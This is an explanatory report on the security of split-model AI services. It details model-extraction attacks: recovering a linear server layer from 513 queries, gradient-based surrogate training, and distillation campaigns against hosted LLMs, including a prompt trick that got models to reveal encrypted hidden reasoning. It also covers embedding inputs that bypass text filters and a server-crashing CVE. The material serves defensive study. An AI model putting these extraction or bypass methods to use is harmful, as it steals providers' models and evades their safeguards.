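# Security risks of split models offered as a shared service

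## How a split-model service works and what a customer can see

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a split model, the first layers run on a customer's device, which sends their output over the internet to a provider's server that runs the rest. Engineers first built split models to make phone apps faster. Later, they also used them to keep raw data on the customer's device and most of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what each layer does) on the provider's server.

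Most security research on split models focuses on a curious provider who tries to work out what the customer typed or photographed. A provider that sells access to many customers also faces a risk from them. Each customer legitimately runs part of the model, and any of them may be malicious, meaning that they use a valid account to attack the provider or other customers.

### One request across the cut

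A split model divides a network into two parts, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). The customer runs the layers in the client part, f₁, and the provider runs the layers in the server part, f₂, which it keeps private. The boundary between them is called the cut point. The customer's side sends the provider the intermediate features z = f₁(x), which some papers call "smashed data" and language-model researchers usually call hidden states. Using a trained model this way is called split inference. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes how it grew out of split learning, in which the two sides train the model across the cut.

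*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) describes the protocol for a language model. The customer's device breaks the prompt into n tokens (words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary) and looks up d numbers for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. It then runs the first few of the model's blocks, the repeated units that make up a modern language model, and sends the output to the server as z, a grid with n rows and d columns. The server runs the remaining blocks, which are the great majority, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, which it uses to pick the next token. The cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker. An image classifier needs only one pass to turn a picture into a label.

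After that exchange the provider has z and the answer, but not the prompt. The customer has the prompt, z, the answer and normally the weights of f₁, which runs on their own hardware, but not f₂. Services differ in how much of the answer they return. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (Okada and Nishio, 2026) models the server part of an image classifier as producing a score or probability for every class. A provider may return the full list or only the top class, and someone trying to copy the model learns far more per query from the full list. The sample response in NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* guide for its NIM language-model server contains generated text and leaves the field for token probabilities empty.

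### Who holds the last layers, and who trains

In the arrangement above, the provider returns the answer. Training across the same cut takes one more exchange, which *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes. The customer sends the features z with the correct label. The server finishes the computation, measures the error as a single number, the loss L, and works backwards to the gradient ∂L/∂z, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each feature changes. The server returns this gradient, and the customer uses it to adjust f₁. A gradient query consists of sending features and a label and receiving the gradient.

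For some customers, sending labels to the server reveals the data they wanted to keep private. When a company fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains a finished model further on its own text, the label at each position is the next token. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels together therefore contain the raw text. The U-shaped arrangement avoids this problem by giving the customer the last layers as well as the first. The model becomes f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), with f₁ and f₃ on the customer's device and f₂ on the server, so the labels stay on the device. This doubles the traffic in each training step, because features and gradients both cross the network twice.

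A customer of a U-shaped service also sees more of the provider's layers. They receive the raw output of the middle part, u = f₂(z), which is usually a long list of numbers, whereas a customer of the two-part service might get one label. In training, the customer computes the loss and sends ∂L/∂u to the server, which propagates it back through f₂ and returns ∂L/∂z. The protocol does not force the customer to send a true gradient. For any list g they send, the server returns Jᵀg, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f₂ at z. The customer can therefore choose both the point z and the direction g in which to probe the hidden part.

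Several customers can also train one model together. Shabbir and colleagues give the example of hospitals with the same kinds of records on different patients. Liu and colleagues describe several ways to organize the training. In the oldest, customers take turns, and each passes its updated client part to the next. In parallel split learning, all customers send features at once, and the server pools them to update its own layers. Split federated learning adds a coordinating server that periodically combines the client parts into one and sends it back to every customer. In all of these schemes, one customer's data changes weights that the others then use, and Shabbir and colleagues list the lack of robust ways to verify the training process as a limitation of split learning. Hospitals pooling records look more like research partners than paying customers, but a provider that sold joint training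 would have the same problem.

### Why providers split models

Okada and Nishio trace the idea to Neurosurgeon, a scheduler that decides which layers of a network a phone should run. Its designers, Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017), first timed AlexNet, an image classifier, on a 152-kilobyte picture. A graphics card in the data center classified the picture in 6 milliseconds, but uploading it took about 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, 180 over LTE and 870 over 3G. Moving the data therefore took over 94 percent of the total time when everything was sent to the cloud, which was the usual practice. A mobile graphics chip could run the whole classifier in 81 milliseconds.

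The layers themselves suggested a compromise. AlexNet's early layers first inflate the data and then shrink it below the size of the original picture, while the slowest layer, which accounts for 45 percent of the computing time on the mobile chip, comes late. A cut just before that layer sends little and leaves the heavy work to the server. Over Wi-Fi it halved the delay compared with cloud-only processing. Neurosurgeon generalizes this by computing, for a cut after layer j,

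delay(j) = device time for layers 1 to j + server time for the layers after j + (size of layer j's output ÷ upload speed)

and choosing the j with the smallest total. Across eight applications, three kinds of wireless connection and two mobile processors, it cut the delay by a factor of 3.1 on average and the device's energy use by 59.5 percent.

Those averages support splitting less than they appear to. When minimizing delay, Neurosurgeon split the network in only one of the 48 combinations, AlexNet on the mobile graphics chip over Wi-Fi. In the other 47 it ran the whole network on either the device or the server, so nearly all of the gain came from picking the better machine. The design also kept no part of the model secret, because the mobile device and the server both held complete copies so that the cut could move with network conditions.

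The speed argument is even weaker for language models. In Fan and Wang's description, every block outputs d numbers for each token, so a deeper cut sends no less data than a shallow one. With d = 4,096 and two bytes per number, a 100-token prompt also grows from a few hundred bytes of plain text to roughly 800 kilobytes of features. Kang and colleagues had already found that networks with layers of constant size offer worthwhile cuts only at their two ends.

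The other reasons to split a model are device limits, privacy and secrecy. He, Zhang and Lee, in *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, list memory, delay and battery power as constraints on where to cut the model. Memory matters because the device has to load all of f₁. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, also give memory as the reason developers partition language models across machines, and they warn that this opens a line of attack that a model running in one place does not have. Secrecy, which a malicious customer threatens, matters most to a provider with a valuable model. Fan and Wang count keeping most of the parameters on the server among the main advantages of split inference, and they observe that vendors have little incentive to release a model in full.

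### Who offers this today

Few split models are deployed, and much of the evidence about attacks comes from laboratory prototypes. This is especially true of edge-cloud vision, in which a camera or phone runs the early layers of an image model. Experiments by He and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, and an eight-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail-sized photographs. Okada and Nishio used ResNet-18, a larger but still modest classifier, on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. Results at this scale are a reason for concern about commercial vision services, but none of these experiments tested one.

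People outside a laboratory have been able to use Petals, a peer-to-peer network in which participants' graphics cards each run a few consecutive blocks of a large language model (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, *Petals*, 2022). The user's own machine keeps the embedding matrix, routes features through a chain of these servers and converts the final output into word probabilities, which makes the arrangement U-shaped. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and fills 352 gigabytes, but the user stores only 3.6 billion parameters, about 2 percent, and needs 12 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Users can read the hidden states between blocks, insert their own modules and request gradients. The servers never update their weights, so different users can run different training jobs on the same machines without interference.

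Petals is an imperfect test case for this subject, though, because it has no paying customers and no secret model weights. Its package page lists Llama 2, Falcon and BLOOM, whose weights anyone can obtain, sometimes after requesting access. The network works only while volunteers supply enough graphics cards, according to Yandex Research's *Petals* announcement. It may be fading. As of March 2026, the code behind its public chat page and web endpoint had not changed since April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* index.

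More recently, some language-model servers have begun accepting embeddings in place of text. The model is split directly after the look-up table, so f₁ is just the embedding matrix. An operator of vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, can turn this on with one flag, as vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* page explains. NVIDIA supports it in NIM and recommends it for privacy. That recommendation is odd for plain embeddings, because anyone with the look-up table can use it to turn them back into text.

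Protopia AI, which sells privacy software, tries to close that gap with a randomized transformation that customers apply to their prompts before sending them. In July 2026 the infrastructure company Rafay (2026) published a reference architecture that puts Protopia's software in front of metered endpoints on shared graphics cards. A bank or hospital would transform its prompts on its own premises and send only the result. This is the closest thing to a split model sold as a multi-tenant service, where several customers' requests run on the same model and hardware. However, it is a plan for operators to follow, and the models it lists, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, have public weights. A companion product on Amazon's marketplace, Protopia AI's *Nvidia Nemotron-3-Super-120B-FP8 Stained Glass Enabled*, costs nothing beyond the computing bill and has no customer reviews.

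None of these offerings combines a secret server part, a cut several layers deep and many paying strangers. Where the weights are public, there is no secret model to steal, so only the attacks on other customers and on the service itself apply directly. Experiments on stealing f₂ are therefore relevant to a product that vendors have good reasons to build but that is not yet among these examples.

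### What a malicious customer can do

A customer who runs f₁ usually has white-box access to it, meaning that they know its weights and can compute exactly how any change in x changes z. A provider can try to prevent this by shipping f₁ as a sealed program or building it into a chip. The customer then has only black-box access and can run f₁ but not read its weights. Okada and Nishio study this "closed" setting, and their results show that it restricts the customer very little. Their user cannot read either part of the model, but still observes z, adds a correction computed by a small network of their own, sends the altered features to the server and receives gradients in return. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on one user's particular mix of images from 88.1 to 93.8 percent. Okada and Nishio used this access for legitimate personalization, but a malicious customer could use it for other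 purposes.

The customer also chooses z freely. With an ordinary, unsplit model, the customer chooses only x and the provider computes everything after that, so f₂ receives only features that a real input could have produced. Many image networks, for instance, contain a step that replaces every negative number with zero. If the model is split right after that step, an honest customer never sends a negative feature, but a dishonest one can send minus one million. In a language model, a prompt of n tokens from a vocabulary of V entries has Vⁿ possible values, each of which is text that a filter can read. A customer who instead sends an n by d grid of numbers can choose values that correspond to no text, and the vLLM documentation confirms that models will process embeddings from outside their vocabulary.

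A provider loses some of its usual controls when customers send embeddings instead of text. vLLM's plain completion endpoint does not add the usual conversation format to embeddings, so the customer has to supply everything, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that normally come from the operator). NVIDIA notes that its server may report zero prompt tokens for a request like this, because it does not compute a token count from embeddings. A provider that charges by the token would have to count the rows of the embedding grid.

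The server's outputs matter as much as its inputs. If the server returns only answers, a customer can estimate the gradient of a score at a point z by slightly changing one feature at a time, which takes about n × d extra queries for an n × d grid of features. If the service supports training, a single gradient query returns the whole gradient. For the 100-token prompt above, one request replaces about 400,000. A provider that never needs to train with its customers can decline to return gradients.

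Finally, the customer shares machines with other customers. According to AWS Neuron's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* page, which covers Amazon's software for its own AI chips, the server batches a customer's embeddings with other requests. Servers also keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to recompute text it has already processed. If customers share this cache, response times can reveal what another customer has asked. Sharing is easy to notice from outside. When Borzunov and colleagues had eight clients use a Petals network at once, each ran about 20 percent slower than it would have alone.

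A malicious customer does not normally receive other customers' features. To reconstruct inputs from those features, they would first have to obtain them, for example from a leaked log. But if every customer gets the same f₁, the attacker has an advantage over most eavesdroppers, because they already have a copy of the function they need to reverse.

The four goals in the table below need different amounts of this access, and disruption needs the least. vLLM's developers warn that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine and that operators should enable the feature only for trusted users. Opening a metered endpoint to any paying customer is hard to reconcile with that advice, unless the operator adds its own checks. One such flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, embeddings supplied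 by a user could corrupt the server's memory, crash it and potentially run the attacker's code. Underhill (2025), in *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution*, quotes researchers at the security company Wiz as saying that any user with access to the interface could exploit the flaw.

| Goal | Access the attacker needs | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the model (model extraction) | Many queries with visible answers | Knowing f₁; choosing z freely; gradients; the raw server output in a U-shaped service |
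| Read other customers' data | Their features and a copy of f₁ (feature inversion), or a cache or processor shared with them | Precise timing of one's own requests |
| Corrupt results | For other customers' results, a part in training layers that they also use; for one's own, free choice of z | White-box access to f₁; gradients |
| Disrupt the service | An account on a server that accepts features | Weak checks on the shape and encoding of what arrives |

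## Copying the provider's layers by querying them

A customer who wants to copy an ordinary hosted model has to reproduce all of it from pairs of inputs and answers. With a split model, the customer already has f₁ and only has to copy f₂. They also know exactly which features z went into f₂ with each query. Because f₂ accepts any vector, they don't need a collection of suitable photographs or text.

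Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, tested how much this helps. They used an existing attack for people with no data, which feeds synthetic inputs to a model and trains a copy on the returned scores. The attack worked much better against part of a classifier than against the whole. With two million queries, it produced an accurate copy of the last five layers of an 11-layer network. Attacks using real photographs from a different dataset succeeded even when the server held more than five layers.

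### A single linear layer

In the simplest case, the server part is only the last layer of an image classifier. Suppose that this layer takes in 512 features and returns ten raw scores, one for each class. ResNet-18 ends in a layer of this size when it sorts CIFAR-10 pictures. The layer computes

s = Wz + b

where W is a table of weights with 10 rows and 512 columns, and b is a list of ten constants. That makes 10 × 512 + 10 = 5,130 secret parameters.

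The customer first sends a vector of 512 zeros. Wz is then zero, so the server returns b. Next they send a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The server returns b plus the first column of W, and the customer subtracts b to get the column. Repeating this for the other 511 positions gives the rest of W. After 513 queries the customer has all 5,130 parameters, exact up to rounding.

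The customer doesn't need such odd-looking vectors, which a provider might try to spot. Any 513 feature vectors will work if they don't all lie in one hyperplane (the equivalent of a flat plane in 512 dimensions). The customer can run 513 ordinary photographs through f₁, send the results and solve a set of linear equations. If a feature is zero for every photograph, the customer can't recover its weights, but those weights have no effect on similar photographs.

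The benefit of hiding the raw scores depends on what the provider returns instead. Many classifiers turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the two scores, so the customer can use the same 513 queries to recover W and b up to a shift that all ten classes share. This shift changes no probability, so the copy behaves identically. Returning only the top class restricts the customer much more. One label out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information, whereas ten scores stored at 16 bits each carry up to 160, so the customer needs many more queries to locate the boundaries between classes.

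Gradients make the job even easier. With the usual classification loss, L = −log p_c, where p_c is the probability that the model gives to the label c, the gradient for a linear layer is

∂L/∂z = p₁w₁ + … + p₁₀w₁₀ − w_c

where w_c is the row of W for class c. If the customer sends the same z twice with different labels, everything except the last term cancels when they subtract one gradient from the other, which leaves the difference between two rows of W. Ten gradient queries at a single point, one per label, give every row up to a shared shift.

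### Why deeper server parts need a trained copy

These methods rely on f₂ being linear. The step that replaces negative numbers with zero, which most networks have between layers, breaks that assumption. With two layers,

f₂(z) = W₂ max(0, W₁z + b₁) + b₂

Positive numbers inside the brackets pass through, and negative ones become zero. As long as the same numbers stay positive, the whole function is linear and the customer can solve for it as before, but the solution holds only in that region of z. A hidden layer of 512 units allows up to 2⁵¹² patterns of positive and negative numbers, far too many to solve one by one. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that used gradients alone to recover the weights of a two-layer network of this kind, but only up to their signs.

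Attackers therefore usually settle for an approximation. They query the provider and train a surrogate model, which starts with random weights, until its outputs resemble the provider's. The surrogate's accuracy is the share of test inputs it labels correctly, and its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, including the same mistakes. A thief who wants a free classifier needs accuracy, but fidelity matters more to someone who plans to use the copy to design inputs that fool the original.

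### Five attacks with the answers blocked

Because copying from answers worked so well, Li and colleagues studied the case where the provider returns none, in split federated learning. The malicious customer knows all the weights of f₁. They also know the number and types of layers in f₂ and its loss function, but not its weights. The server returns no labels or scores, but it does answer gradient queries, because joint training requires them.

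Three of the five attacks use no images from the provider's training set.

- **Craft-ME** starts from random noise and a chosen label. The customer sends a gradient query, alters the noise in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for 20 or 50 steps until the provider's model assigns the noise to that label. They then train a surrogate on many such pairs of noise and label. At 20 steps each, 100,000 queries yield 5,000 pairs.
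- **GAN-ME** uses the gradients to train a generator, a network that produces low-loss inputs for any label on request. The customer penalizes the generator for making inputs that are too similar. The inputs never look natural, but there is no limit to how many the customer can make.
- **GM-ME**, for gradient matching, needs real images that resemble the training data. The customer requests gradients for each image under several labels and trains the surrogate to produce the same ones.

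If S is the surrogate, the loss that GM-ME minimizes for an image x with label y is

L_GM = ‖∇ₓL(S(f₁(x)), y) − ∇ₓL(f₂(f₁(x)), y)‖²

The provider's server returns the second gradient only with respect to z, but the customer knows f₁ and can backpropagate it to x.

The other two attacks assume that the customer holds some of the provider's labelled training images, as a participant in joint training would. **Train-ME** attaches randomly initialized layers to f₁ and trains the result on those images in the ordinary way, without querying the provider. **SoftTrain-ME** adds gradient queries for every possible label of each image. It estimates how plausible each wrong label is by comparing its gradient with the gradient for the right label, and trains the surrogate on these estimates as well.

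The main test used VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier that scored 91.89 percent on CIFAR-10. The provider had already trained the model and was only fine-tuning it, so the server's weights barely changed. Attacks that needed gradients could make up to 100,000 queries. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy in percent when the server held the last two, five or eight layers.

| Attack | Attacker's data | Gradient queries | 2 server layers | 5 server layers | 8 server layers |
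|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | Random noise | Yes | 91.64 | 83.46 | 35.48 |
| GAN-ME | Random noise | Yes | 91.86 | 84.93 | 18.82 |
| GM-ME | CIFAR-100 images | Yes | 92.02 | 80.28 | 12.45 |
| Train-ME | 1,000 training images | No | 92.05 | 90.82 | 70.28 |
| SoftTrain-ME | 1,000 training images | Yes | 91.99 | 90.48 | 71.32 |
| Training without f₁ | 1,000 training images | No | 49.64 | 49.64 | 49.64 |

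With two layers on the server, every attack matched the original model, and GM-ME agreed with it on 99.87 percent of test images. With eight layers there, the three attacks that used no training images did badly, and GM-ME scored close to the 10 percent expected from guessing.

The Train-ME result matters most to a provider. The attacker had 1,000 of the 50,000 training images (2 percent). Training a whole network on them gave 49.64 percent accuracy, but starting from the client part raised this to 90.82 percent with five layers missing. The 41-point gain came from the six client layers that the provider had supplied. These layers already extracted useful features from images, so 1,000 examples were enough to train the missing layers. Even with eight layers missing, the attack took about five minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with an hour and a half for GM-ME.

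An ordinary subscriber to a finished model would not normally have the provider's training images, but they might have similar ones and, if the service returns answers, could use the provider's model to label them. The attack can also work without images from every class. An attacker with images from only five of the ten classes still reached 88.90 percent with five server layers, though one with images from a single class reached 46.75 percent.

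Blocking answers is also a weaker restriction than it appears. With the loss −log p_c, the gradients g₁ to g₁₀ that the server returns for one z under the ten labels always satisfy

p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p₁₀g₁₀ = 0

whatever the depth of f₂. The probabilities also add up to 1, so a customer who requests all ten gradients can normally solve for them and recover the answer that the provider withheld. This costs ten queries per input and works only if the weights stay still in the meantime. None of the five attacks does it. SoftTrain-ME collects the same gradients but uses them for a rougher estimate. The poor results for gradient attacks on eight layers may therefore understate what gradient access allows, since attacks that use answers did well against large server parts in the same paper.

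### Where the attacks fail

The attacks seem less effective on harder problems than in the earlier VGG-11 results. On CIFAR-100, where the original model scored 68.64 percent, Train-ME with 1,000 images fell more than 20 points short when five layers were on the server. GM-ME reached 68.4 percent with three layers on the server but only 1.28 percent with five. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, the attackers tried to copy MobileNet-V2, a classifier built for phones. Their copy fell about 10 points short of the original even with only two layers on the server.

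The architecture also affects how well these attacks work, but a provider could not easily rely on it for protection. Train-ME did much worse against ResNet-20 than against VGG-11 when the server held a similar share of the layers. Li and colleagues also count MobileNet-V2 among the more resistant designs. Yet GM-ME's copy of MobileNet-V2's last five blocks reached 91.86 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 93.82 percent for the original, a far better result than the same attack achieved on VGG-11.

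A model that is still learning is harder to copy through gradients, because each gradient was computed from weights that have since changed. When ten customers trained VGG-11 from scratch, Craft-ME fell to 35.58 percent with five server layers and GM-ME to 12.13 percent. The attackers' noise also lowered the target model's final accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Train-ME still reached 89.86 percent, this time with 5,000 images, because it does not depend on gradients.

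Limiting queries weakens the attacks less than a provider might hope. When the server held five layers, cutting the budget from 100,000 queries to 10,000 lowered the scores of the three attacks that use no training images by 4 to 15 points. When it held fewer than four, most of these attacks still worked with 1,000 queries. Hiding the design of f₂ stopped only GM-ME, which failed when the surrogate's layers differed from f₂'s in number or width. The other attacks were little affected, except GAN-ME when the surrogate's layers were too narrow.

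Depth therefore protected f₂ better than keeping its design secret or setting a modest query limit. A provider can keep more layers on the server, but Li and colleagues found that this exposes more of the customers' data.

### From small classifiers to language models

Later research on split learning mostly treats a copied model as a tool for some other attack. Shabbir and colleagues list "functionality stealing" as a way to reconstruct private data, and none of their four families of attack covers stealing the model for its own sake. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) describes an attack on U-shaped split learning that trains a small surrogate on limited labelled data to match intermediate features with labels, then uses what it has learned to interfere with training in targeted ways. The same survey includes an attack called Steal, Finetune and Implant, which builds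 a stand-in model to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

The experiments by Li and colleagues provide little direct evidence about language models. Their eight-layer case is the closest match to a typical split language model, where the server keeps nearly all of the blocks. A customer who holds only the embedding matrix has even less to start from, and would have to reproduce the behaviour of almost the entire model to copy it. Several companies are accused of doing this to ordinary hosted models in 2026.

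Their method is distillation, which in current usage means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Distillation copies abilities rather than weights. None of the models in these cases was split, and the customers sent and received text, but the cases still show how many accounts a determined customer can open and how a provider can respond.

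Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the largest numbers. In February the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accused companies bought access through resellers whose networks spread requests over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

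Other providers reported similar campaigns. Google counted over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in one of them, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company shows users only a summary because the full text is valuable training material. But its software also gave customers an encrypted copy of the full text. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that users pasted this copy into a new conversation and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it shut the operation down.

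The evidence about who ran the campaigns is weaker than the evidence that they took place. Anthropic cites network addresses, request metadata and confirmation from industry partners. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot AI for a "core cluster" of the activity but, as Johnson points out, published no technical evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce said in September that US allegations of this kind lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

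### What account controls achieve

A provider can respond by checking who its customers are, limiting their queries, watching for suspicious patterns and returning less information. Anthropic tightened verification for education, security research and startup accounts, the kinds that fraudsters used most. These checks make accounts more expensive, but the resellers could evidently afford to pay more. New accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

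The same networks weaken any limit on queries per account. Anthropic's figures work out to roughly 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, and OpenAI's to four prompts per user over the two busiest days. The 100,000 gradient queries in the VGG-11 experiments, spread over 24,000 accounts, would also come to about four each. Copying a shallow server part takes so few queries that one account may be enough. With a daily limit of 1,000 queries, a customer could still copy the linear layer in an afternoon, and Train-ME would not be affected by any limit. Query limits make more sense for a large server part, where the attacker needs millions of answers and has to pay for them.

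Anthropic has tried to make extracting Claude's reasoning even more expensive. According to 许's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the company sets tighter quotas for accounts that keep trying to do this, and since September 24 it has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block.

Detection has the best reported results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that a set of new methods reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. 许 reports that these methods include filters that wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, and that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI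 model distillation* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers extracted reasoning from an earlier request in 54 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

Both companies were measuring their own defences. OpenAI's comparison also changes the model and the safeguards together, so it isolates the effect of neither. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) notes that OpenAIrelease no rate of wrongly blocked requests with the comparison. That rate matters because honest customers make similar requests. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, warns that every common extraction method it lists also has harmless uses. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for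 expert data analysis with complete reasoning. Its purpose becomes clear only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

A split service could use some of this detection unchanged, because shared payment methods, synchronized timing and related network addresses look the same whether a customer sends text or features. Filters that read prompts would not work, because the server receives only the features z. The provider would have to train new filters on features, and these would need to recognize copying by customers who send the features of ordinary photographs.

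The remaining option is to return less information, but evidence on whether this works conflicts. Anthropic trained one model on Claude's full reasoning and another on summaries of it. According to 许, the first scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, and the second scored 71.8 percent. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on computer security tasks, then improved both student models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. 日本時事新聞 reports that with the largest budget for thinking, the student trained on full reasoning scored 36.0 percent on the ExploitBench test and the one trained on summaries scored 26.2 percent. With a small budget, the student trained on summaries did better, scoring 18.0 percent against 13.6 percent.

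Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic. They argue that a realistic attacker will keep training the copy after distillation, and that tests which stop earlier make defences look better than they are. Using data easily available from current services, they improved a model's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden text. OpenAI's extra training was light, so a longer run might have closed the gap it found. Even with the reasoning hidden, the student models learned a great deal from summaries. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that examine whole batches of requests may work better than those that alter each answer.

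For a split classifier, the equivalent restriction is to return only the top label and refuse gradient queries. This prevents the ten-query attack on a linear layer and all the gradient-based attacks on deeper ones, and a provider gives up little by doing it if its customers never train. Copying from labels is still possible, but slower.

The stricter controls also burden honest customers and the provider. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's newer models discard their earlier reasoning if a developer's program edits the conversation history, which can raise costs, slow down responses and make answers worse. Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now need prior approval. Anthropic told 许's readers much the same about its own changes and added that it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. A smaller provider with a few large customers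 may find it harder to afford such a loss, particularly if it cannot tell which of them is copying the model.

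## Recovering hidden weights from internal features

A service whose product is a list of internal features, such as a U-shaped service, cannot return only the top label. An encoder service also returns internal features, but its customers run none of the model's layers before the cut. They upload a picture or a passage of text, receive a feature vector, and build their own classifier or search engine on top of it.

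Other designs let the customer handle internal features, or even the weights, but hide them with random numbers called masks. Masks fail if the customer can change a hidden value without knowing what it is, or if the masks share a pattern that the customer can detect after collecting enough of them.

### Encoders sold by the query

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, copied image encoders by training a surrogate to return the same vectors as the provider's model. A vector of 512 numbers stored at 16 bits each gives the attacker up to 8,192 bits of information, thousands of times more than a single label.

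The attacker needs a collection of unlabelled images, which don't have to resemble the provider's training data. They send each image x to the target encoder f_t once and keep the vector that comes back. They then train the surrogate f_s to minimize

L = average of ‖f_t(x) − f_s(x)‖ + λ × average of ‖f_t(x) − f_s(a(x))‖

where a(x) is a randomly flipped, recolored or grayscale version of x, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term provides extra training examples without extra queries. A stricter version would compare f_s(a(x)) with f_t(a(x)), which means paying for another query for every altered image. The attack reuses f_t(x) instead, because the usual training method for these encoders teaches them to give an image and its altered versions nearly the same vector. The number of queries therefore equals the number of images.

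One target was CLIP, an OpenAI encoder trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Training CLIP took 432 hours on 592 data-center graphics cards, while copying it took 53.9 hours on one card and used 113,000 images. Liu, Jia and colleagues then built classifiers for handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs on both encoders. Those built on the copy were at least 93 percent as accurate as those built on CLIP. These images are fairly easy to classify, so the copy may have lost more of CLIP's broader abilities than the figure suggests.

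They also copied an encoder that the company Clarifai was selling. Training and testing the four classifiers through Clarifai's service cost $931.60, while stealing the encoder cost $16. A customer who planned to use the service heavily would have had a strong financial reason to copy the encoder first.

Two other attacks from the same period support the basic finding. Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) also found that training directly on returned vectors takes few queries and produces accurate classifiers. Cont-Steal changed the loss so that training moves the surrogate's vector for an image toward the provider's vector for that image and away from the provider's vectors for other images.

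Altering the vectors before returning them gave little protection. Liu, Jia and colleagues found that rounding each number did not make the stolen encoder any worse. Setting all but the largest numbers to zero and adding carefully chosen errors both made it worse, but they did so by making the original encoder less useful to honest customers.

Text encoders are just as exposed. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the search performance of commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere for less than $300. They could also combine several providers' models into one surrogate, or train a surrogate that returned shorter vectors and still performed competitively in search. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), which reviews such attacks, describes an attacker who sees only the input text and output vectors but has unrestricted access to the service. Limiting queries would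 therefore make the attack harder, but because the attack costs so little, the limit would also restrict many honest customers.

An attacker can also use a surrogate of a text encoder to reconstruct the text behind its vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes a method that trains the surrogate on a small leaked set of texts and vectors, then applies it to other vectors. Some providers add watermarks, hidden patterns in the returned vectors that may help them recognize a copy later. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) studies this defence and gives avoiding the provider's charges and launching a competing service as the main motives for copying. A watermark can support a legal claim against a competitor, but it does little to stop a customer from keeping a copy for private use.

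A customer of a U-shaped service could use the same method by training a surrogate S so that S(z) matches the returned vector u = f₂(z). None of these encoder studies tried this on the middle blocks of a large language model, where the surrogate might also have to be very large.

### What token scores reveal about the last layer

When a language model returns scores for its whole vocabulary, a customer can recover part of the model without training anything. The last layer multiplies a hidden vector h, which has d numbers, by an output matrix W with one row for each of the V tokens. Every list of scores therefore lies in a d-dimensional subspace, and d is usually much smaller than V. For example, if a model has 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, its 100,000 scores are determined by only 4,096 numbers.

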